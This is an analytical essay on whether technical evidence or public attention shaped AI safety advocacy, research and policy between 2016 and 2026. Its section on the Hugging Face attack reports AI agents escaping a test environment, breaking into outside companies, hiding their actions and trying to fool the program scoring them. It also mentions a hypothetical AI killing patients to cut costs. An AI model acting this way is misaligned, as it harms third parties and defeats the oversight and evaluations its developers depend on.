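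India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers emphasised economic development and access to AI for poorer countries, subjects that had received little attention at Bletchley.

South Korea's general law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly ten years after Lee Sedol's defeat. The National Assembly had passed it in December 2024, so it was not a response to any system released in 2026. The government presented it mainly as a foundation for becoming one of the world's three leading AI powers, much the same ambition as in 2016. Unlike the 2016 plan, the law requires developers of the most powerful systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, to identify and reduce risks. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

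## Cases in which capability and attention moved separately

Technical evidence and public attention increased within months of each other in 2022 and 2023, so those years alone cannot show which one changed safety strategy. Cases in which only one increased are more useful.

In the table below, the technical news score depends on how much a development should have surprised people who already followed the research. The attention score counts only attention to severe harm from AI, so AlphaGo scores low despite its huge audience. The last three columns list changes that followed each case, whether or not the case caused them.

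| Case | Technical news for specialists | Public attention to AI risk | Advocacy | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | High | Low | MIRI did less outreach | MIRI planned for shorter timelines | South Korea invested in AI |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Low | Low | Little change | Dispute over publishing models | Little change |
| GPT-3, 2020 | High | Low | Little change | Anthropic's founding | Little change |
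| ChatGPT, 2022 | Low | Low at launch, high within six months | MIRI began public outreach | Bengio shortened his timelines | EU dispute over general-purpose models |
| GPT-4, 2023 | High | High | Pause letter and extinction statement | First government testing institute | Bletchley summit, US executive order |
| Reasoning models and longer tasks, 2024–25 | High | Low | 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI, *AI 2027* | More technical grants | US and Britain put less weight on safety |
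| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | High | Unclear | Anthropic asked for binding rules | No clear change | White House became a gatekeeper |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | High, but disputed | High by September | Staff letter, Amodei's call to slow down | OpenAI paused training | Bills in Congress, voluntary accord |

No row combines little technical news with immediate attention to AI risk. ChatGPT's release comes closest, but Americans' concern rose only in the following months, when GPT-4 also came out. Neither cause is always necessary, since the activity of 2014 and 2015 would score low in both columns but still brought the field its first large gift.

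The eight rows are not independent either. Much of GPT-4's audience came from ChatGPT, and Mythos had alarmed officials before the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the same people also appear in several cases. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy in 2016, helped to build GPT-3, co-founded Anthropic and wrote the best-known call for a slowdown in 2026. Anyone who scores the cases now also knows what happened next, which may influence the scores.

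Because evidence accumulates, the last event before a decision tends to get too much credit. Suppose an executive puts the odds of urgent danger at 1 to 9 and will act once they are even. Two incidents each multiply her odds by 3:

1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1

She acts after the second incident, although the first changed her odds by the same factor.

### Four tests

Timing is the simplest test of whether attention or technical evidence caused a change in strategy, because publicity cannot explain a decision that came before it. The kind of change is also a clue, since technical news should mostly affect forecasts, research plans and grants, while attention should mostly affect how much people campaign and whom they address.

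Knowing who changed their strategy also helps identify the cause, because specialists should react first to technical evidence, and people who learn about AI from the news to publicity. The reasons people gave at the time are better evidence than later recollections, though organisations may leave out reasons that make them look bad.

### More evidence and less political interest, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first reasoning models, announced in September 2024, were much better than its earlier models at problems that take many steps. OpenAI reported that o1, one of the new models, solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o.

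In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, published a measure that was easier to project into the future. It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model could complete half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. If the trend continued, the horizon in hours after *m* months would be:

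1 × 2^(m/7)

After five years that comes to about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. The projection assumes that the trend continues and that success on tidy test problems carries over to ordinary jobs.

Politicians were losing interest in safety during the same months. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei complained about this mismatch between political attention and danger in a January 2026 essay. He thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language, and that the later fashion for discussing opportunity ignored many real threats. He also thought real danger was much closer in 2026 than in 2023.

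On 20 March 2025, five weeks after the Paris summit, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its effort on AI had varied. It gave two main reasons for the change. Because of the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress, it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were settled.

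Neither reason depends on publicity. METR's measurements came out only a day before 80,000 Hours' announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), so they probably did not prompt it, although some staff may have already known of them. The announcement is more cautious, using "within the next decade" instead of "by 2030".

The decision counts as a strategy shift because it involved real sacrifices. The organisation planned to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, and to list jobs in other fields only if they met a higher standard. One critic wanted it to start a separate AI service instead, arguing that newer groups could not quickly replace a general careers site developed over thirteen years. The critic added that if AGI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics even more. Staff replied that they had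 to decide how to use their existing time and website, and that the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was.

The evidence hypothesis explains the timing of 80,000 Hours' change and its stated reasons well. It explains the kind of change less well, because the organisation planned more public communication, including videos, as well as more recruitment. Evidence had led an organisation already worried about AI to address a wider audience when officials were less interested.

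*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a similar case. The scenario, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity. One of its forecasting methods extended METR's trend. The group wanted a large audience and found one that included Vice President JD Vance, who said in May that he had read it. American policy did not become more cautious as a result, but the group kept working on the problem and by July 2026 had published "Plan A", a proposal for an international agreement to slow AI development, with a supplement on how countries could check each other's compliance.

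MIRI's book and the superintelligence statement, both from autumn 2025, fit less well with the idea that campaigns need a surge of public attention. Both asked the public to support drastic action when neither American nor British leaders wanted it. But the public's reaction in 2023 had encouraged MIRI, so earlier attention may have influenced its plans.

### Claude Mythos and binding rules

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The public could not try the model, so officials were responding to Anthropic's alarming account of what it could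 do, whereas in 2023 they had been responding to a popular product.

Amodei gave Mythos as a reason for changing the policies he supported. In 2025, Anthropic had supported laws that mainly required companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have burdened companies while missing the worst risks. He thought Mythos had made the danger to cybersecurity undeniable. He now wanted outside experts to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

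Evidence of a specific danger partly answers the worry about "sign uncertainty" that had held back Open Philanthropy, because it can show what to test for. General evidence that AI is dangerous does not show which law would help. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, and a rich company might be able to afford strict tests more easily than its smaller rivals.

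On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code and warned that AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face almost seven weeks later.

Protesters had made a related demand before Mythos. In a March opinion piece in Fortune (2026), one of them asked Anthropic to commit to stopping if other companies did. The debate was also moving elsewhere before July. In June, Elmore wrote that the idea of a pause was "zooming through the Overton window". She campaigns for a pause and is not a neutral observer, but she wrote this before the July incident, so it could not have influenced her.

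### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and then broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

An incident like this supplies evidence and draws attention at the same time, so the score in the table cannot separate the two. The evidence was also unusual because it was mainly about what the agents would do without being asked and how poorly OpenAI had monitored them. Experts already knew that leading models could find security flaws.

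Much of that news arrived five weeks later, in late August, when two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, published a 91-page report on the attack. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the report showed that more agents took part than outsiders had known, and that they cooperated and tried to hide what they had done. The report also corrected the usual explanation of their motive. The agents could already work out the test answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the program that would score them.

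Ajeya Cotra, whose timelines had moved gradually between 2020 and 2022, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

Other specialists were less surprised. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that a model told to hack would unsurprisingly do so, especially with its safeguards removed and a thousand copies running. He thought human extinction was a very big step beyond this. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* also described the behaviour as unsurprising, but because people worried about AI had long predicted it. By Bayes' rule, an unsurprising event gave little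 reason to revise either of these very different views.

The public reaction was uneven at first. On 25 July, Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the attack had opened the Overton window wide, but warned that the window had not stayed open after ChatGPT. One reader said the attack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. But when Sam Altman visited Congress four days later, he told reporters that Hugging Face had "not really" come up, according to notes Zvi quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*. Jasmine Sun, a writer who had been covering opposition to data centres, told ChinaTalk that in mid-August people were still far more worked up about data centres.

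OpenAI reacted before public attention had peaked. Altman said in late July that the company had paused training after the attack, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He did not specify which models the pause covered. Astral Codex Ten took the pause as a sign that OpenAI was not exaggerating the incident for publicity, because pausing would delay products and cost money. OpenAI knew more about the incident than anyone outside the company, so evidence is a more likely cause of the pause than news coverage, though fear of lawsuits or regulation may have contributed.

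Legislators used the incident to support specific proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its users in a crisis, and Lieu cited the attack as a reason. Another bill borrowed much of its content from the state laws in California and New York. On 3 September, sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They had written their laws before the attack, so the attack may have made them more determined without changing their minds.

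### What the staff letter reveals

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The public list had 1,134 signatures when a GitHub user saved a copy that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and the total later approached 1,400.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that no company wants to slow down alone. It does not mention the attack. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also find that the implicit claims of *Pacing the Frontier* concern automated research. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the case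 for preparing to slow down was already sound before the attack.

Although the letter came soon after the incident, work on it probably started before 21 July, since it would be hard to agree on a text and find more than a thousand signers at rival companies within a week. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, and OpenAI helped with the wording. The attack may have persuaded some people to sign, and it certainly gave journalists a reason to connect it with the letter. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* said that the attack had demonstrated the same risks that the letter described.

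In June 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies. The 2026 letter had 1,134 signers on its first day. The share who withheld their names was 46 per cent (six of 13) in 2024 and 24 per cent (267 of 1,134) in 2026. The 2024 signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept employees silent, so some of the growth in signers may be because speaking had become safer.

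Support from senior people made it safer still to back the letter. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped to "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This knowledge was shared within the industry, which is different from public attention. An engineer could learn from the list of signatories that her managers would tolerate talk of a slowdown, even if her neighbours had never heard of the letter.

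It also helped that the 2026 letter asked only for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate stop, so it could attract executives who still opposed a pause. Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who supported the 2023 pause letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that the 2026 signers disagreed with each other in their comments.

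Events other than new capabilities can also mobilise AI staff. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had prompted the letter. Staff at Google and OpenAI may have found it easier to sign in July because so many colleagues had signed a few months earlier.

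### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet.

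In his June essay, written before the attack, he wanted mandatory tests and the power to block dangerous models, but warned against stricter measures that went beyond the evidence. By September, after the attack, he wanted companies to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Anthropic had already asked for a way to coordinate a pause, so the change was smaller than the two essays alone suggest, but it still followed the evidence he cited.

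Amodei also said that a pause "made little sense" to him in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger systems. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument could be a convenient justification after the fact for not having slowed down earlier, but Nora Belrose had published a similar one in September 2023. If the argument is right, better models let researchers achieve more during a slowdown and also make continuing more dangerous.

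Publicity may have influenced when Amodei published his essay, although he does not list it among his reasons. Days earlier, Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, and musicians were sharing his post. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto called the timing "impeccable" because others had prepared the audience. Altman, who supported the essay, said OpenAI had been discussing the same idea for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The companies had therefore probably begun to reconsider before the September publicity.

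Commercial motives are another possibility. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution could appeal to some investors, and a slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors. But a slowdown could just as easily reduce the growth that investors were paying for, so commercial motives do not clearly favour publishing the essay.

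By mid-September the public was hearing about the attack as well as data centres. Sun told ChinaTalk that editors had long dismissed warnings about AI as speculative, or as based on artificial tests, and that the hacking of a real company had changed their minds. She thought existing anger at AI companies had helped the story spread. Lambert was not convinced that the public cared, and Sun doubted that AI would be among voters' top five issues. Pew's latest survey, conducted in June, was too early to test these impressions.

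Wider attention did not always bring accurate information. The Indian Express called the attack an "experiment", and Outlook India described a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Sun, who had followed events closely, misremembered their order within two months, placing the staff letter before the attack. Later interviews will therefore be a poor guide to what caused what.

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Companies could still act on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. Amodei now wanted Congress to require such evaluators at other companies too, and to set speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

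## When it makes sense to follow public attention

The choice between research and advocacy depends on how well each is likely to work, as well as on how great the danger is. Publicity can improve the prospects of advocacy without changing anyone's view of the technology, so an organisation can have good reason to start campaigning when newspapers take an interest. Sometimes, though, an organisation that does this can fairly be criticised for caring more about publicity than about evidence.

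### An illustrative model

Suppose an organisation can spend its next year on either technical research or advocacy. Let p be the probability that dangerous AI arrives soon, and s the probability that the research succeeds in time to prevent a disaster. Let r stand for receptivity, meaning here the probability that the advocacy persuades governments to take effective action. If the stakes are the same either way:

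value of research = p × s

value of advocacy = p × r

All the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | p | s | r | Value of research | Value of advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| After a technical surprise | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |
| After the surprise and a rise in attention | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| After a surprise that ruins the research | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

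At first, research is worth twenty times as much as advocacy. A technical surprise then doubles the probability that dangerous AI arrives soon and makes researchers less likely to finish in time. Both kinds of work become more valuable, so the organisation has good reason to raise more money and work faster. But research is still worth fifteen times as much as advocacy, so the surprise is no reason to start a campaign. Later, a famous product makes officials and journalists far more willing to listen, and r rises from 0.001 to 0.02. Advocacy is now worth a third more than research, although the organisation has learned nothing new about AI.

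The probability of danger drops out of the comparison because it multiplies both values:

(p × r) ÷ (p × s) = r ÷ s

In this model, a change in p alone affects how much work an organisation should do, but never which kind it should prefer. So if an organisation turns to advocacy after a burst of publicity, an outsider can't conclude that headlines shaped its view of the danger. It would be fair to criticise the organisation for this if its estimate of p rose and fell with the news coverage.

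Technical evidence can also reverse the ranking without any publicity. In the last row, s falls to 0.0005, perhaps because a new system defeats the methods researchers were relying on. Advocacy is then worth twice as much as research, even though few people are paying attention and advocacy is no more likely to work than before. MIRI's turn to advocacy involved both a fall in s and a rise in r.

The model leaves out a great deal. Organisations can divide their effort, and an institute's first policy specialist may achieve more than its fiftieth researcher. Research and advocacy also affect each other's chances, because a campaign that wins a delay gives researchers more time, and researchers can supply the tests that a law needs. One event can change p, s and r together, as the attack on Hugging Face probably did. A successful campaign could also produce a harmful law. Finally, staff need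 time to change jobs, and if learning the new work takes a year, receptivity may have fallen again by the time they are ready.

### The case against waiting for attention

If receptivity can rise twentyfold, an organisation might put off all public work until it does. Leicht says in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people who propose politically hopeless measures often defend them by predicting that the public will want them after a dramatic AI event.

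Leicht thinks the event may come too late or not at all. AI companies' safeguards could stop amateurs from doing harm with their models, which would make small incidents rare. The first visible harm might then come from a determined group that found a way around the safeguards, and it could be enormous. Mass unemployment might never produce a shock if firms hired slightly fewer people each year.

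The public may also not recognize that AI caused a disaster. After a large cyberattack, people would see the power cuts first and might learn much later that the hackers had used AI. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people debate whether doctors should have kept such patients alive. Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who have already learned what it would mean.

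The attack on Hugging Face was easier to interpret than these scenarios, because OpenAI itself announced that its agents were responsible. Leicht also expected near misses to have little political effect, yet this incident hurt nobody and still led to bills in Congress.

His warning that attention may settle on a different issue has held up better. He expected that a scandal over faked videos or a wave of job losses might come first, and that politicians would then call on unions and employers instead of AI safety specialists. In 2026 data centres drew attention in a similar way. In one exit poll after November's congressional elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures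 to restrict data centres. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about electricity bills and how many about losing control of AI. Attention to one subject can still help the other. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

Politicians may also have too little time to use the attention they get. On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the window for AI policy was open "for now", and he wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Within a week, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window was "essentially shut" until after the elections. Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass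 a bill by unanimous consent that would require companies to have an off switch under their own control. He thought any other AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably until the new Congress met in January. The public was still interested. But Congress had little time left, and President Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted.

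Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which gave supporters of regulation more votes but increased the risk that AI safety would become a partisan cause. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that many proposals will stall because Trump can veto them, most need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that some future committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

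Even so, interest lasted long enough to produce detailed proposals. By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, was the only one with sponsors from both parties, and it would also let a government body limit how fast companies' models improve. Apart from emergency powers to halt a release, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A law passed when public concern is at its height can therefore take effect long afterwards.

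Leicht also argues that the first shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and rarely revise them. OpenAI is a counterexample, at least among companies. Lehane wrote that, because of the recent jump in capabilities, it was now supporting some California bills it had not endorsed before. Attention can also come too early. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* points out that the 2022 window opened before the most serious harms, so advocates had to ask for rules about systems nobody had built yet. They also faced organised, well-funded opposition.

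### The dispute over preparation in 2023

Around July 2023, a LessWrong reader asked why a field that had expected powerful AI for two decades had so little ready when the public became interested. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* compares the missing plans to those the Pentagon keeps for possible wars. The reader wished the field had prepared media training, teaching materials, answers to common objections and contacts in politics.

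Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that he had prepared for a surge of interest, which he came to expect during 2022. He thought that in 2023 language models would do well enough on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. Before ChatGPT's release, he had also noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work substantially and spent the time on outreach.

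His group ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk, and he began to write an overview of catastrophic risks and a textbook. In the summer and autumn of 2022, he also worked on a paper for general readers arguing that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. He held the finished paper for months so he could publish it when GPT-4 came out. He thought an earlier paper, for machine-learning researchers, had appeared about a year too soon.

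Hendrycks's account suggests that a specialist can use technical evidence to predict public attention. He expected a test score to set off a commercial race that would draw the public's attention. But he described this forecast only after it had come true. He may also have been right partly for the wrong reason, because Google became alarmed after ChatGPT had become popular.

Another participant doubted that holding a paper back helps much. Early publication gives other researchers time to build on the work, and the author can promote it again when the subject is in the news. Journalists might prefer a scientist who had made the argument a year earlier. Nobody knows how many readers Hendrycks's paper would have had if he had published it in 2022.

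Some people defended the lack of preparation. One argued that the field had been tiny, and that most outreach projects had been "well below the bar" set by its members' existing work. Jason Matheny had founded CSET, for example, and the journalist Kelsey Piper had been writing for Vox since 2018. The remaining candidates were mostly technical researchers with no particular talent for talking to the public. A media plan would also have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which arguments they would have to answer. For fifteen years, the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and there had been no sign that this would change so suddenly.

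Much of this disagreement comes down to one probability, which the earlier model can include. Let q be the chance that attention rises before a plan goes out of date. Suppose that when attention is high, r is 0.02 for an organisation with a plan and 0.002 for one without. Then:

value of preparing = p × q × (0.02 − 0.002)

With p at 0.4 and s at 0.015, research is worth 0.006. If q is 0.1, preparing is worth only 0.0007, so the defenders are right. If q is 0.9, preparing is worth about 0.0065, slightly more than research. These numbers are also invented, but they show how Hendrycks and the defenders could both have acted sensibly, because he saw signs in 2022 that people planning in 2018 could not have seen.

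One researcher regretted part of the result. This person had expected AI safety to become mainstream and the quality of debate to fall, and had joined an AI company partly to advise the people making important decisions there. But they had assumed that the field's requests would grow more ambitious as it gradually convinced more people. The researcher wrote that anyone who had foreseen such a sudden change would have wanted more "huge asks" ready.

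A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute described a missed opportunity. In about 2019, staff there discussed the hostility between researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who worried about catastrophe. They thought it might get much worse once AI risk became a mainstream subject. They had practical remedies in mind, such as helping researchers from each group attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to organise them. The dispute broke out in 2023, much as they had feared. The former member still thought the staff had been right to do other things. Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival that people at the United Nations later read.

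Lack of staff was only part of the reason the field was unprepared. Several participants recalled that many people in the field distrusted mass persuasion and discouraged those who wanted to try it. The competition that Hendrycks's group held in 2022 was controversial on LessWrong because it looked too much like political advocacy, and one organiser said such attitudes had put people off. Others had long imagined that a lone genius or a small team would build AGI in a basement. Public policy would do little against that danger, so they saw no reason to prepare for a public debate.

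Another participant rejected the question's premise, arguing that communication had gone well since ChatGPT because of twenty years of groundwork. The participant cited sympathetic newspaper coverage, leading scientists' signatures on the extinction statement, and British funding for safety research. A Washington policy worker added that perhaps a hundred people there already worked on AI policy, most since before 2022, and that few spent time on LessWrong. The field had people ready to work on policy, but its policy requests were less well prepared.

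### Preparing for the next surge

After political interest in safety fell in 2024 and 2025, more people argued that advocates should use quiet periods to prepare. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, who works at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends drafting rules that have no chance of being adopted now but might after an alarming incident. She also wants advocates to try to persuade more people and to look for measures that governments already want for other reasons, such as better preparation for cyberattacks. Those measures would be useful even if attention never returned.

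Past crises give some support for writing proposals early. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, describes how the American bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crash. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the Patriot Act within weeks. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

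The blogger admits that in all three cases the text came from inside government, so outside advocates may find it harder to do the same. The examples also include only crises that led to new laws, and some crises, such as school shootings, seldom do. The blogger thinks AI safety organisations have plenty of proposals and mainly lack long-standing relationships with the congressional staff who decide what goes into a bill.

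*You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a post from 2026, advises every AI organisation to keep a list of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and to update it twice a year. The title refers to the last weeks before COVID-19 became the world's main political problem. When the author asked worried people in AI policy what they would do in such a moment, the usual answer was that they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The author reports that some groups had done similar planning and found it very helpful after the attack on Hugging Face, but does not name them or explain what they did better.

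A prepared plan can also be bad. The post gives the Iraq War as an example of American officials using a crisis to act on an old idea. An organisation that announces an emergency too soon can damage the credibility of everyone else who is worried. The author expects fear of doing this to make most groups act too late. Plans can also be too specific. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that governments agree in calm periods on measures with interchangeable parts, so that they can choose the parts that fit the crisis that occurs.

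The off-switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran shows how hard it is to get the details right. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that companies offer to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors may have written the bill too quickly or, since two days is little time to write one, used an existing draft designed for a different kind of accident.

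Some advocates object that preparing for a later crisis can become an excuse for doing too little now. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* warns that without a plan, governments might adopt harmful policies, such as strictly limiting the use of AI while companies keep training stronger models. One commenter replied that such limits could slow AI down by reducing profits and investment, and wanted advocates to push for them immediately so that the public would know whom to turn to after a disaster. Another thought the limits would leave people with less experience of weaker systems before a dangerous one arrived.

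Readers of the checklist post also disagreed about whether the great crisis it described had already begun. One pointed out that OpenAI had stopped training. Another thought a real opportunity would resemble the aftermath of Pearl Harbor, with governments ready to spend on the scale of the Cold War. The author agreed that advocates should keep campaigning but expected at least one bigger shock. An organisation cannot know at the time which surge of attention will be the largest, so if it saves its best proposals for a later one, it may never use them.

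AI companies are preparing too, and they have more money. The industry had more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists in the United States, by gabsherm's count. In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI, and by November it had turned this into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of very severe harm. The draft would also override some state laws, but the three bills before Congress in December left stronger state laws in place, so Anthropic's early start had not given it control over the terms.
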